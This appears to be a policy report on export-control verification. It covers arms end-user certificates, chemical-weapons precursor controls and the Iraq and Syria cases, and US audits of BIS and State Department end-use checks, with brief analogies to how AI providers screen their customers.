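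In 2017 Conflict Armament Research reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought weapons from EU countries and passed them to Syrian opposition groups without the sellers' permission, which their purchase agreements required. Islamic State forces had then obtained some of these weapons, including an anti-tank weapon that reached them within two months of leaving the factory. The sellers knew who the buyers were. The United States requires its own customers to promise, on every DSP-83, not to transfer weapons without its permission.

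Small Arms Survey (2008) found that arms can be diverted at any point from loading to years after the authorized user receives them. A certificate records what its signer promised on one day near the start of that period.

### Counting forgeries and broken promises

It would help to know how often diversion begins with a forged certificate rather than a real one. A few more telephone calls to verify certificates could prevent most cases if most involved forgeries, but would achieve little if most involved complicit governments.

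The available totals do not show how often diversion involves forged certificates. GRIP cites more than 11,093 cases of diversion that Conflict Armament Research had documented in 23 countries since 2011, but does not divide them between forged papers, unauthorized retransfers, theft and capture. An investigator can use a rifle's serial number to trace the original sale, but needs the exporting government's files to learn whether the certificate behind it was forged. A government that was careless may not want to share those files.

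The sample is also unrepresentative. Investigators find weapons in the war zones they can reach, so they miss weapons that went to criminals, to peaceful countries or to places too dangerous to visit. Because they record only diverted weapons, their total cannot show what share of all exports was diverted.

UN panels have an even narrower sample. They investigate countries under embargo, where forged papers are especially useful because no seller can legally name the true buyer, and they publish only what they can document. The United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001) records that the chairman, Martin Chungong Ayafor, told the Council that the panel had left out evidence that did not meet its standards. The Liberian cases show that both forged and genuine certificates were used for large shipments, but they are a poor guide to how common either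 is in the trade as a whole.

### What better paperwork can fix

The Liberia panel recommended a standard certificate with the name, address and telephone number of the signing authority, and the same details plus a licence number for each broker. Naming the brokers would be valuable because the same people kept reappearing. Minin, for example, was involved in both the Burkina Faso and the Côte d'Ivoire deals. The signing authority's telephone number is less useful because a forger can print his own. A licensing officer should get the number from another source, such as the OSCE list of national contact points, to which governments contribute voluntarily.

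Governments could also keep registers of the officials entitled to sign end-user certificates, so that exporters could spot a signatory who was invented or had retired. A register might have led someone to ask why the head of the Presidential Guard was signing for Burkina Faso's defence ministry, although the government would presumably have vouched for him.

A register of the certificates themselves would do more to prevent fraud. If the issuing ministry numbered each certificate and recorded the goods and quantity, a blank form that a clerk had sold for $200 would have no entry. If exporting states also recorded each licence they granted, a trafficker could not use one certificate for five million cartridges to buy five million from each of two countries. The trafficker would then have to corrupt the people who keep the register as well as the person who signs the certificate.

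Secure paper with watermarks or raised seals makes a convincing forgery more expensive, but only if someone handles the original. The Wassenaar list calls for the original or a certified copy. The U.S. Department of State requires ink signatures on the DSP-83, then has applicants upload the form to an electronic system. An officer looking at the uploaded image cannot feel a seal or hold the paper up to the light to check its watermark.

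A digital signature would suit that process better. The signer's computer calculates it from the document's text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Verification fails if a broker changes 100 rifles to 1,000 or moves the signature to another document. But a digital file is easy to copy perfectly, so exporters would still need the register to detect when a valid certificate is used twice. A corrupt official could also still sell his signature by letting someone else use his key.

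Exporting states could also do more with the frauds they discover. EU countries must share cases of forged or violated certificates with one another through an online system, subject to "relevant national considerations." But sharing these cases is not enough. In the Security Council's debate on the Liberia report, Singapore's representative complained that successive panels had named the same criminal networks, and asked what use a database was if nobody acted on it.

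All of these remedies help an exporter establish who made a promise, but not whether that person intends to keep it, because a dishonest official's certificate is identical to an honest one's. An AI provider that verifies a customer's passport has the same problem, since a real passport does not show what its holder plans to do. The EU decision reflects this limit for arms, stating that certificates do not replace a full assessment of risk in each case. For Burkina Faso, such an assessment would have meant looking at the president's alliance with Taylor, and for Karni, counting the spark gaps.

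Authentication is still worthwhile because it makes diversion harder to arrange and harder to deny. If exporters always confirmed certificates with the issuing ministry, a trafficker could not simply forge one. He would need help from an official, perhaps a senior one, who would be risking his career and whose name would stay on file. Investigators traced the forged Guinean certificates to a front company, but they traced the Burkina Faso certificate to the head of the Presidential Guard.

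## Chemical precursors and end-use declarations

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. The chemical industry makes thousands of products from far fewer ingredients, so most precursors for chemical weapons also have civilian buyers. According to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, textile firms use thiodiglycol for dyeing, plastics makers use phosgene, and triethanolamine goes into cosmetics and cement. Iraq bought thiodiglycol in the 1980s to make mustard gas.

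Chemicals are harder to check after delivery than guns or machines. They have no serial numbers, a buyer can mix one supplier's product with another's, and a factory uses them up. An inspector who finds an empty tank can't tell from it whether the contents went into dye or weapons. Governments therefore rely heavily on what the buyer declares and on whether the quantities add up.

### The Australia Group

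In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded by controlling exports of certain chemicals. According to the Australia Group's *History*, these controls were not uniform, and buyers were soon trying to get around them. At Australia's suggestion, officials from 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to discuss how to make their controls more effective. The Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union.

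The Australia Group is an informal arrangement with no legally binding obligations. Its participants agree by consensus on common control lists, which each country then writes into its own law. Brockmann (2025) counts five lists in *The Australia Group at 40*. One covers precursors, one covers chemical plants and equipment, and three cover biological equipment and disease agents. Listing a chemical does not ban its export, and most countries refuse few licence applications.

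Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a licensing officer should consider whether the stated end use is appropriate, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, and how good the recipient country's own export controls are. If a distributor is involved, the officer should also consider whether it can provide an authenticated certificate that names both the importer and the ultimate end user.

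Before licensing a listed item, the government should also be satisfied that the buyer does not intend to re-export it, or that the buyer's government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. Otherwise, it should get an assurance that nobody will send the item to a third country without the licensing government's consent.

The guidelines include a catch-all rule for unlisted items that works like the EU's. The group adopted it in 2002, and a statement published by the Acronym Institute describes it as the first such clause in any export-control regime's public guidelines.

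Participants also follow a "no undercut" policy. Suppose Japan refuses to license a shipment of thiodiglycol to a dye works. If the dye works then orders the same chemical from Germany, the German authorities must consult Japan before granting a licence. This stops a buyer from trying one country after another, but the policy has gaps. Germany does not have to follow Japan's advice. The policy applies only to the same consignee, so a buyer can try again through a new front company. It also does not cover refusals made under catch-all rules or bind countries outside the group.

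### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a binding treaty with 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The treaty bans chemical weapons and sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them.

| | Examples | Exports to countries outside the treaty |
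|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Forbidden since April 29, 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

For its first three years, the treaty allowed members to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-member countries if they obtained an end-use certificate. It then banned these sales, except for some consumer goods and products containing only small amounts of a listed chemical.

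For Schedule 3 chemicals, the certificate has to come from the recipient state. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* says that it must state:

- that the chemicals will be used only for purposes the treaty does not prohibit
- that nobody will transfer them again
- their types and quantities
- their end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users

American exporters must get an end-use certificate from the importing government, so a private buyer can't vouch for itself. But a government that wants the chemicals for weapons can sign the certificate, as Burkina Faso's did for guns, and the treaty does not require it to agree to a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that the certificate does not replace an export licence.

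The treaty requires no such certificate when one member sells a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another. Instead, each member reports every year how much of each chemical it imported and exported, country by country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the importer's figures with the exporter's. If Belgium reports sending 500 tonnes to Brazil and Brazil reports receiving 400, the OPCW writes to both and asks them to resolve the difference.

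These differences are a long-standing problem, and most of the causes Rautenbach and Kumar list are innocent. A ship may leave in December and arrive in January. Two countries may count mixtures differently, or a clerk may confuse units of weight. Some governments also lack laws that let them collect the data. The OPCW (2024) found that only about two-thirds of members had laws fully covering the reporting of transfers by July 2023. Because harmless mismatches are so common, a real diversion can be mistaken for a clerical error.

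### Sales made before the controls

Some of the largest known sales to weapons programmes probably broke no export rule. Melchemie, a Dutch company, sold Iraq a chemical that Iraq used to make mustard gas. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Appeal hearing in case against Melchemie et al regarding mustard gas attacks* (2026), a statement by lawyers for Iranian victims, puts the total at 1,850 tonnes, in three deliveries that Iraq ordered in 1982, 1983 and 1984. The declared use was agricultural pesticides, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch firms face legal action over Iraq mustard gas claims* (2023). Iraq placed the first two orders before governments responded to the UN's findings, so a licensing officer may have had no reason to question the declared use.

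The Dutch government knew more than the paperwork showed. *Dutch state knew firms supplied Saddam’s poison gas programme* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes archive research by the investigative journalism site Follow the Money. By 1984 army intelligence had satellite images of Iraqi poison gas factories and detailed lists of the chemicals Iraq was buying, yet the government let Dutch companies keep supplying key ingredients. A catch-all control would have let the government act on those lists, but it would have stopped the sales only if the government had chosen to use it.

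In 2023 a court in The Hague dismissed the victims' claim against Melchemie because it could not establish that the company knew, or should have understood, what Iraq was doing with the chemical. Newsday reported that the court held a second supplier, formerly called KBS Holland, liable after the company did not appear in court. According to Drimble's *Hof* (2026), an appeal court also ruled in September 2026 that Melchemie, now called Otjiaha, was not liable.

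British companies made similar sales to Syria. In July 2014 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that they had exported several hundred tonnes of precursors in 1983, and similar amounts in 1985 and 1986. The chemicals had legitimate uses in plastics and pharmaceuticals, but Hague judged that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents, including sarin. He said that Britain had since tightened its controls, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law or describe any checks on the buyers.

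The disclosure came almost 30 years after the sales, after Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and while British officials were reviewing old files. Some of the exports took place after Britain helped found the Australia Group, whose lists were still short in the mid-1980s.

### Sales that broke the rules

By the late 1980s American law required special licences for exports of chemicals that could be used in poison gas, and forbade sending them to Iran, Iraq or Syria. Alcolac International, a Baltimore company, sold thiodiglycol that went to Iran and, officials believed, to Iraq. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* describes how customs officers found out.

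In 1987 and 1988, an Iranian diplomat in Bonn arranged three shipments of thiodiglycol from Alcolac via Greece, Pakistan and Singapore. The first two, totalling 90 tons, got through. Customs officers had noticed that Alcolac's records were vague about where its chemicals were going. They intercepted the third shipment, replaced its 120 tons of thiodiglycol with water, and followed it.

The same investigation exposed a second route through a Brooklyn company called Nu Kraft, which bought another 500 tons from Alcolac in four shipments between November 1987 and March 1988. The documents listed customers in Western Europe, and the chemical did go to Antwerp and Rotterdam. Three of the shipments then went on to Jordan, and officials believed their final destination was Iraq. They could not trace the fourth. Alcolac pleaded guilty in early 1989 to knowingly violating export laws.

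Customs officers had been looking harder at chemical exports because of a scandal in West Germany. A company called Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Libya said the plant made medicines, and the company's papers described a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. West German officials investigated the company and at first reported no evidence against it. At the start of 1989, *The New York Times* made public American intelligence about the plant. In 1990 a German court sentenced Imhausen's managing director to five years in prison.

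Imhausen's main contribution was the plant itself, so controlling the quantity of precursors would not have been enough. The Australia Group's guidelines now say that nobody should defeat their purpose by transferring a whole plant designed to make chemical weapons or listed precursors. Brockmann writes that exposing the affair led to significantly stronger export controls.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who was Nu Kraft's customer and European representative, was Iraq's most important supplier of thiodiglycol. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes the Dutch appeal court's findings that he made 20 shipments between 1985 and early 1988, totalling at least 1,116 tons, and that he was Iraq's only supplier after 1984. Dutch prosecutors said he moved chemicals from Japanese producers through Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Singapore under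 labels such as "flame retardants" (Taipei Times, 2005).

At his trial, van Anraat said he had thought the thiodiglycol was for the textile industry. Several witnesses, including a Japanese business associate, testified that he knew it could be lethal. His claim was also hard to believe because his customers, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, were the Iraqi government and a firm connected to its oil ministry. The original producers sold to companies in other countries, so they could not easily have noticed the mismatch between these customers and textile use.

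Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was released and moved to Iraq, where he lived until 2003. Dutch courts later convicted him of complicity in war crimes, a much more serious charge than exporting without a licence, and gave him a final sentence of sixteen and a half years. He lost very little of his profit, because the state could claim only what he had made on chemicals used in nine particular attacks. A court ordered him to pay 3,493 euros.

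From 2014 to 2016, three Belgian companies sent Syria 168 tonnes of chemicals, including 96 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent in disinfectants and paint that can also serve as a nerve-agent precursor. The isopropanol needed no treaty certificate because it is on none of the treaty's schedules and Syria had joined the treaty in 2013. But since 2013 the EU had required a licence to send concentrated isopropanol to Syria, and the companies had not applied for one.

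The companies said that they had not known about the new rule and that their customers made paint and varnish. Belgian customs had let the shipments leave, but later brought a case. The magazine *Knack* and Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, revealed the exports in 2018, partly through UN trade statistics. An Antwerp court convicted the companies in 2019, fined them, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The prosecution did not have to prove that the isopropanol had reached a weapons programme, and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

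### How inspectors compared the records in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission asked Iraq how much of each ingredient it had imported, used and destroyed, and asked foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq. If suppliers had shipped more than Iraq declared, or Iraq could not account for its purchases, the inspectors knew what to ask about next. This method is called a material balance.

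The method's best-known success concerned biological weapons. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for cultivating bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but the laboratories needed only a tiny fraction of that amount, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but it denied until August that it had put them into weapons.

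The figures for thiodiglycol are less consistent. The Hague District Court (2011) cites an expert's report on Iraq's 1995 declaration to the inspectors, which lists 3,225 tons of imports during the 1980s, of which van Anraat supposedly supplied 1,400. The deliveries in an official Dutch report add up to only 1,116 tons. His share of Iraq's total would therefore be 43 or 35 percent, while the appeal court settled on "at least 38%." The 284-ton difference may reflect hidden sales, shipments with no surviving invoice, or a mistake in Iraq's declaration.

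Declared consumption can be just as unreliable. In 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document listing the chemical bombs dropped during the war with Iran. Hans Blix, who led the later UN inspections, told the Security Council in 2003 that the document recorded about 13,000 bombs, while Iraq had declared using 19,500. The other 6,500 would have held roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. After the American-led invasion that year, investigators found old chemical munitions in Iraq but no such stockpile, so the discrepancy, though real, did not mean that the weapons still existed.

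### A worked example

Suppose an ink factory buys a precursor as a solvent. Inspectors know from similar factories that a tonne of ink takes about 60 kilograms of the precursor. The factory declares the following figures for one year.

| | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on January 1 | 20 |
| Declared purchases | 300 |
| Stock on December 31 | 40 |
| Used during the year (20 + 300 − 40) | 280 |
| Expected use for 4,000 tonnes of ink | 240 |
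| Unexplained use | 40 |

The inspectors then ask the suppliers for their records, which show 360 tonnes shipped to the factory. A 25-tonne shipment sent in December and received in January explains part of the difference from the factory's declaration, but the factory received another 35 tonnes that it did not declare. Including the unexplained use, 75 tonnes are missing.

The accuracy of that figure depends on the assumed rate of use. If factories of this kind use between 55 and 65 kilograms per tonne of ink, expected consumption would be between 220 and 260 tonnes, and the missing amount between 55 and 95 tonnes. This is large enough to justify a visit, but the factory might still have an explanation, such as a leaking tank or a discarded batch of ink.

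To do this, inspectors need quantities from both buyer and seller, and a realistic rate of use. They would have missed the 35 undeclared tonnes if they had seen only the factory's books, and a more careful manager could have adjusted the production figures as well so that the books balanced. The suppliers' records alone would have shown how much the factory received, but the inspectors would have had nothing to compare it with.

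Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can see a Schedule 3 plant's records only if the inspected country agrees that access would help the inspection. Iraq had much less choice about sharing records, because it had lost a war and was under sanctions. An AI customer's declared business could in principle be compared with its usage log in the same way, if anyone knew how much use such a business normally needs.

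The method also works less well for chemicals with very large markets. If the uncertainty in the rate of use is about 8 percent, the ink factory could divert 15 tonnes a year and no one could tell from the totals. A national industry that uses 5,000 tonnes could hide about 400. Thiodiglycol was easier to track than phosgene would be because fewer companies make and use it, and an order for hundreds of tons is unusual.

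### Whether the controls reduced supply

In Iraq's case, the controls seem mainly to have changed who sold the chemicals. Most or all of its other thiodiglycol suppliers had stopped selling to it by 1984 under international pressure, and van Anraat took their place. He bought from producers in the United States and Japan, although both countries had controls and belonged to the Australia Group. The Dutch appeal court concluded that his deliveries let Iraq continue its gas attacks almost "in full force."

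A rough calculation from the court records supports this. If van Anraat supplied 1,116 to 1,400 of Iraq's 3,225 tons, others sold it about 1,800 to 2,100 tons before they stopped. Van Anraat delivered 420 to 520 tons a year between mid-1985 and February 1988. If the others spread their sales evenly over the five years from 1980 to 1984, they averaged about 365 to 420 tons a year, and Iraq's yearly supply did not fall after they stopped. If they made all their sales in the last three of those years, they averaged 600 to 700 tons a year, and the supply fell by roughly 15 to 40 percent.

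There is some evidence that the controls made buying harder. Van Anraat's first shipment did not reach Iraq until around the summer of 1985, so Iraq seems to have received no new thiodiglycol for at least several months. It then depended on one man, so arresting him could have stopped its imports. Iran had to use a diplomat and three transit countries to get 90 tons, and paid for another 120 that turned out to be water. These obstacles would probably have mattered more to a poorer buyer, or one not at war.

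The controls may also have encouraged countries to make their own precursors. Iraq built precursor plants near Fallujah. This required equipment and expertise but made Iraq less dependent on foreign chemical sellers. A fall in recorded imports can therefore overstate how much the controls limited a weapons programme.

The effect since then is harder to judge, because nobody publishes a count of the sales that controls prevented, and a buyer who expects a refusal may never apply. Syria is a discouraging example. The Australia Group had been coordinating controls for 28 years when Syria joined the treaty in 2013, yet Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. Syria may have bought some of the ingredients before the controls were in place, as the British sales suggest, and it might have built a larger stockpile if there had been no controls.

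The group also covers less of the world's chemical industry than its current members would like. Brockmann notes that only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, and that Kazakhstan is the only outside country to have formally committed to the guidelines. Russia and China do not participate. China has an enormous chemical industry and has sponsored UN resolutions that question this kind of export control. A buyer refused by every participant can still look for a seller in either country, where the no-undercut policy does not apply.

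## How US agencies select checks and act on the results

US officials visit only a tiny share of the foreign companies that receive American exports, so how much they learn depends on which companies they pick. The visits do little good unless someone acts on the results. In 2026 the Commerce Department's auditors published two reports on checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and found serious failings in how it chooses companies and how it follows up.

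### The five steps of a BIS check

Suppose BIS wants to check the milling machine that the Ohio manufacturer sold to a pump factory in Malaysia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides the process into five steps:

1. Targeting. An export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations, and proposes a check on the machine.
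2. Scheduling. The specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the factory or both, and tries to get the invoice and shipping papers from the exporter. The officer who will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy.
3. Inspection. The officer visits the factory, collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends a rating.
4. Documentation. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
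5. Reporting. The specialist takes whatever further action the rating requires.

A favorable rating requires no further action. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, for example that the factory that bought a machine has passed it to someone else. An unverified rating means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the factory refused entry or because there was no factory at the address.

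After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must add the factory to an internal watch list, so licensing staff look harder at any later application that names it. An unfavorable rating also requires an investigative lead, which starts an inquiry into whether anyone broke the rules and whether BIS should open a case. After an unverified rating, the specialist can nominate the factory for the Unverified List. BIS publishes that list, so exporters are warned as well as officials.

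The results also affect which checks are chosen later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of firearms exports, explains that BIS uses its watch list to select new checks. If a specialist forgets to add a suspicious company, that company's next shipment is less likely to attract attention.

BIS guidance allows 14 days for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. GAO found that records stayed open for an average of 159 days for pre-license checks and 91 days for verifications. The case system does not store the date of the visit, so BIS can't easily tell whether the delay comes from the travel or the paperwork.

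### How few exports BIS checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks, or about one for every 565 license applications it processed in calendar year 2025.

BIS stations export control officers at embassies and consulates, and they made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 11 of these positions when the fiscal year began. If all 11 were filled and BIS added no more, each officer averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, while also training foreign companies and dealing with local governments.

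*Export Controls* (2025), the second GAO report with that title, covers BIS's staffing. It shows that checks rose by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023, from 1,033 to 1,509, while licence applications rose by 53 percent. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it would need.

Coverage looks much lower when measured against all exports. The second of the 2026 audits, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), concerns China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 post-shipment verifications there in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, a period with 9,349,553 exports, or about one verification for every 14,600 exports. The yearly number of verifications ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

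This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total counts every export transaction equally, whether it is a shipment of soybeans or a crate of chip-making parts. When the auditors wrote that BIS checks less than 1 percent of all US exports, BIS similarly objected that most exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, are not risky enough to justify a visit.

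BIS is right that a fair measure would include only risky exports, but neither BIS nor the auditors say how many there are. If 1 percent of the exports to China and Hong Kong were risky, and BIS chose only from that 1 percent, it would have selected about one in 146 of them.

### Choosing from millions of shipments

Because coverage is so low, agencies need a good method for selecting checks. For the May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

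BIS issues guidelines on which exports to check first. Most of the specialists gave no sign of using them, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Some checked whether the companies had broken the rules before, and others did not describe doing so consistently. None had done a risk assessment for their region.

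The auditors accept that specialists need some flexibility. The bigger problem is that the specialists kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. Without that record, BIS would have no good way to notice if five-year-old shipments led to more or fewer violations than recent ones, and to adjust.

The specialists also had poor tools. They worked through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack." BIS designed its case system to track investigations, and the system cannot combine data from several sources or suggest shipments to check. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export systems, so they reviewed spreadsheets prepared by more experienced colleagues.

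BIS already knew about these problems because the same office had reported in 2020 that specialists were using different methods and that BIS could not tell whether their choices met its criteria. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data in the case system.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit and disputed the other two. Those it accepted included written procedures, training, and controls to make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up.

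The first recommendation was to study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools. BIS said that it was already working on such tools, as funding allowed, and that a study would waste resources. The auditors decided that this work met the recommendation's purpose and marked the recommendation as implemented.

Second, the auditors asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS answered that the number depends on changing government priorities and on where its officers can go, and that an arbitrary target would tempt staff to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks, and asked it to reconsider. BIS's worry about rushed visits is a reasonable argument against a badly chosen quota, but doesn't justify skipping the analysis. Without it, BIS cannot say whether 1,840 checks a year is nearly enough or far too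 few.

### Missing records and missed follow-up

Congress now requires BIS to report on end-use checks every year, according to a 2025 note by the law firm Akin, *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress*. BIS's summary of its checks for fiscal 2025 does not include their ratings. The May audit gives ratings for the 676 checks that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus.

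| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent of these checks were "non-favorable" and that this showed the checks were effective. That figure combines 38 checks that found signs of a violation, under 6 percent of the total, with 94 that the officer could not complete. Both shares also depend on which companies BIS chose to visit, so they are weak evidence about exports in general.

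The auditors then examined all 132 checks with unfavorable or unverified ratings and 25 favorable ones that they picked themselves. For 111 of these 157 checks, the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. Specialists produced documents for 79 of the 111 when the auditors asked. For seven, they could not find anything, not even the officer's trip report.

Most of the sample had bad ratings, so these numbers do not show how many of the 676 checks lacked records. But a foreign company can lose its American suppliers because of a bad rating, so BIS most needs evidence in those cases. Supervisors also sometimes decided final ratings without all the evidence, because specialists had left out photographs, emails or shipping documents from the visit.

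Follow-up was poor as well. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had no investigative lead. BIS says a party should go on the watch list within days of an unverified rating, but specialists added only 26 of the 94 such parties on time. They added another 53 late, in one case after 706 days, and did not add the other 15. They made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked. BIS blamed the heavy workload when sanctions on Russia and Belarus were expanding.

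The public Unverified List had even bigger gaps. None of the 29 unverified checks from 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from 2023 did. Nominating a company is optional, but specialists told the auditors that they should have done so in 19 more cases. In one of these, a company had ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. An American exporter who looked the company up would not have learned that BIS had failed to find it. Similarly, an AI provider that closed a suspicious account without recording who was behind it would have no warning when that customer signed up again.

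### Visits in China that nobody made

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's June audit tracked the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong from approval to closure. BIS gives specialists ten days after they receive an officer's findings to submit a favorable result to a supervisor, and five days to submit an unfavorable one. The audit found that 99 of the verifications had stayed open for months or years.

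Nobody had made the visit in 23 of those cases. The exports involved were worth about $1.75 million. At BIS's request, the public version of the audit omits what they were. The missed visits were less than 4 percent of the total, but BIS had selected the 642 cases from more than nine million exports, so it had considered each of the 23 worth visiting.

For most of the other 76 checks, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the check and sent it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. During these delays, specialists had failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to put Chinese companies on the watch list in 13.

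BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks, so a supervisor has to open the records one by one to find them. BIS does not plan to add reminders because it intends to overhaul its computer systems.

BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations: to monitor all verifications from approval to closure, and to report regularly on their status to the assistant secretary in charge. It objected to the wording of the main finding, which said BIS "has not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls, because end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. This objection to the wording is fair, since the audit did not assess BIS's criminal cases or penalties. The auditors replied that end-use checks are still BIS's main way of verifying that nobody has diverted an export.

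### Who makes the visit

The quality of a check also depends on who conducts it. GAO found that export control officers conducted about 55 percent of the checks on firearms and related items in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Special agents who travelled from the United States in BIS's Sentinel teams conducted 38 percent, and diplomatic staff conducted the remaining 7 percent.

The officers know both the regulations and the region, but most of Africa and the Americas had no officer as of October 2024. Of the 36 countries that the US government considered most at risk of firearms diversion or misuse, 26 were outside any officer's area. Sentinel teams can go there, but they usually travel between May and September and have to plan weeks ahead, so they can rarely make a pre-license check within 14 days. When they can't, BIS asks someone at the embassy to do the check as a "favor."

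The person who carries out a check often works for the International Trade Administration, whose job is to promote American exports. Its officers made 14 of the firearms checks, mostly before BIS had decided on the licence. In 11 of the 14, the officer who made or assisted with the check was also responsible for recruiting local companies to attend the SHOT Show, an American trade fair for guns. In two cases, the officer signed up the company as a delegate to the fair while completing the check on it.

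GAO did not show that any of these ratings were wrong, and 14 checks is a small number. Still, an officer who reported a problem could have blocked the kind of sale he was there to encourage. Staff at Cadence had a similar conflict of interest, because they earned commissions from a customer they should have questioned. In six countries, trade officers made every firearms check, so BIS had no one else's findings to compare with theirs.

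GAO also found that local embassy employees had made at least two checks alone, in a country the US government later classed as high-risk. BIS forbids this except in extraordinary circumstances, and the officials GAO spoke to had not known about it. Commerce agreed to write rules on who may make checks and how to handle conflicting duties.

### How the State Department picks its cases

State's Blue Lantern programme covers fewer exports than BIS does and checks a larger share of them. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of Department of State End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine* (2023), State authorized more than 18,000 exports in fiscal 2022 and made 305 checks, or about 1.7 percent. Of these checks, 115 (38 percent) took place at least partly before State issued the licence, compared with 3 percent at BIS in fiscal 2025, so State has more chances to stop a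 bad sale before shipment.

The State Department begins with a watch list of about 295,000 names. When a company applies for a licence, staff compare the parties on the application with the list. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and began checks on more than 390 licences or applications. That is about one check for every 445 matches, though some checks may not have started with a match.

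The staff therefore choose which cases to visit based on how sensitive the technology is, conditions in the destination country, unusual shipping routes, and whether the foreign parties are unfamiliar. Looking for unfamiliar parties helps catch new front companies, which have no history and so are unlikely to be on a watch list. If a check has an unfavourable result, State can refuse the licence, remove the company from other licences, update the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

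State and BIS began sharing their watch lists in 2019, so that a company which failed one agency's check would attract the other's attention. The agreement expired in November 2022, and officials noticed about two weeks later. The agencies kept exchanging the lists informally but had not signed a new agreement by January 2025, according to GAO.

### Counting every weapon

Under its Golden Sentry programme, the Defense Department must account for every one of its most sensitive weapons by serial number. Officials must do this within 90 days of an item's entry in a central database and every year after that. The rule covers weapons such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, as well as night-vision devices. The department can attempt a complete count because there are far fewer of these items than dual-use exports, and because the governments that receive them have agreed to inspections. Officials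 then know which items are missing, whereas they know nothing about the exports left out of a sample like BIS's.

The war in Ukraine made such a count very difficult. The US embassy in Kyiv closed in early 2022, and American officials could not resume even limited inventories there until October. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in designated items. Overdue inventories do not show that weapons were diverted, and the military news site Task & Purpose noted that the evaluation did not look into whether any had been.

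The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share of items fell from 60 percent a year earlier to 12 percent by May 31, 2024, even though the value of the items sent had risen to $2.6 billion.

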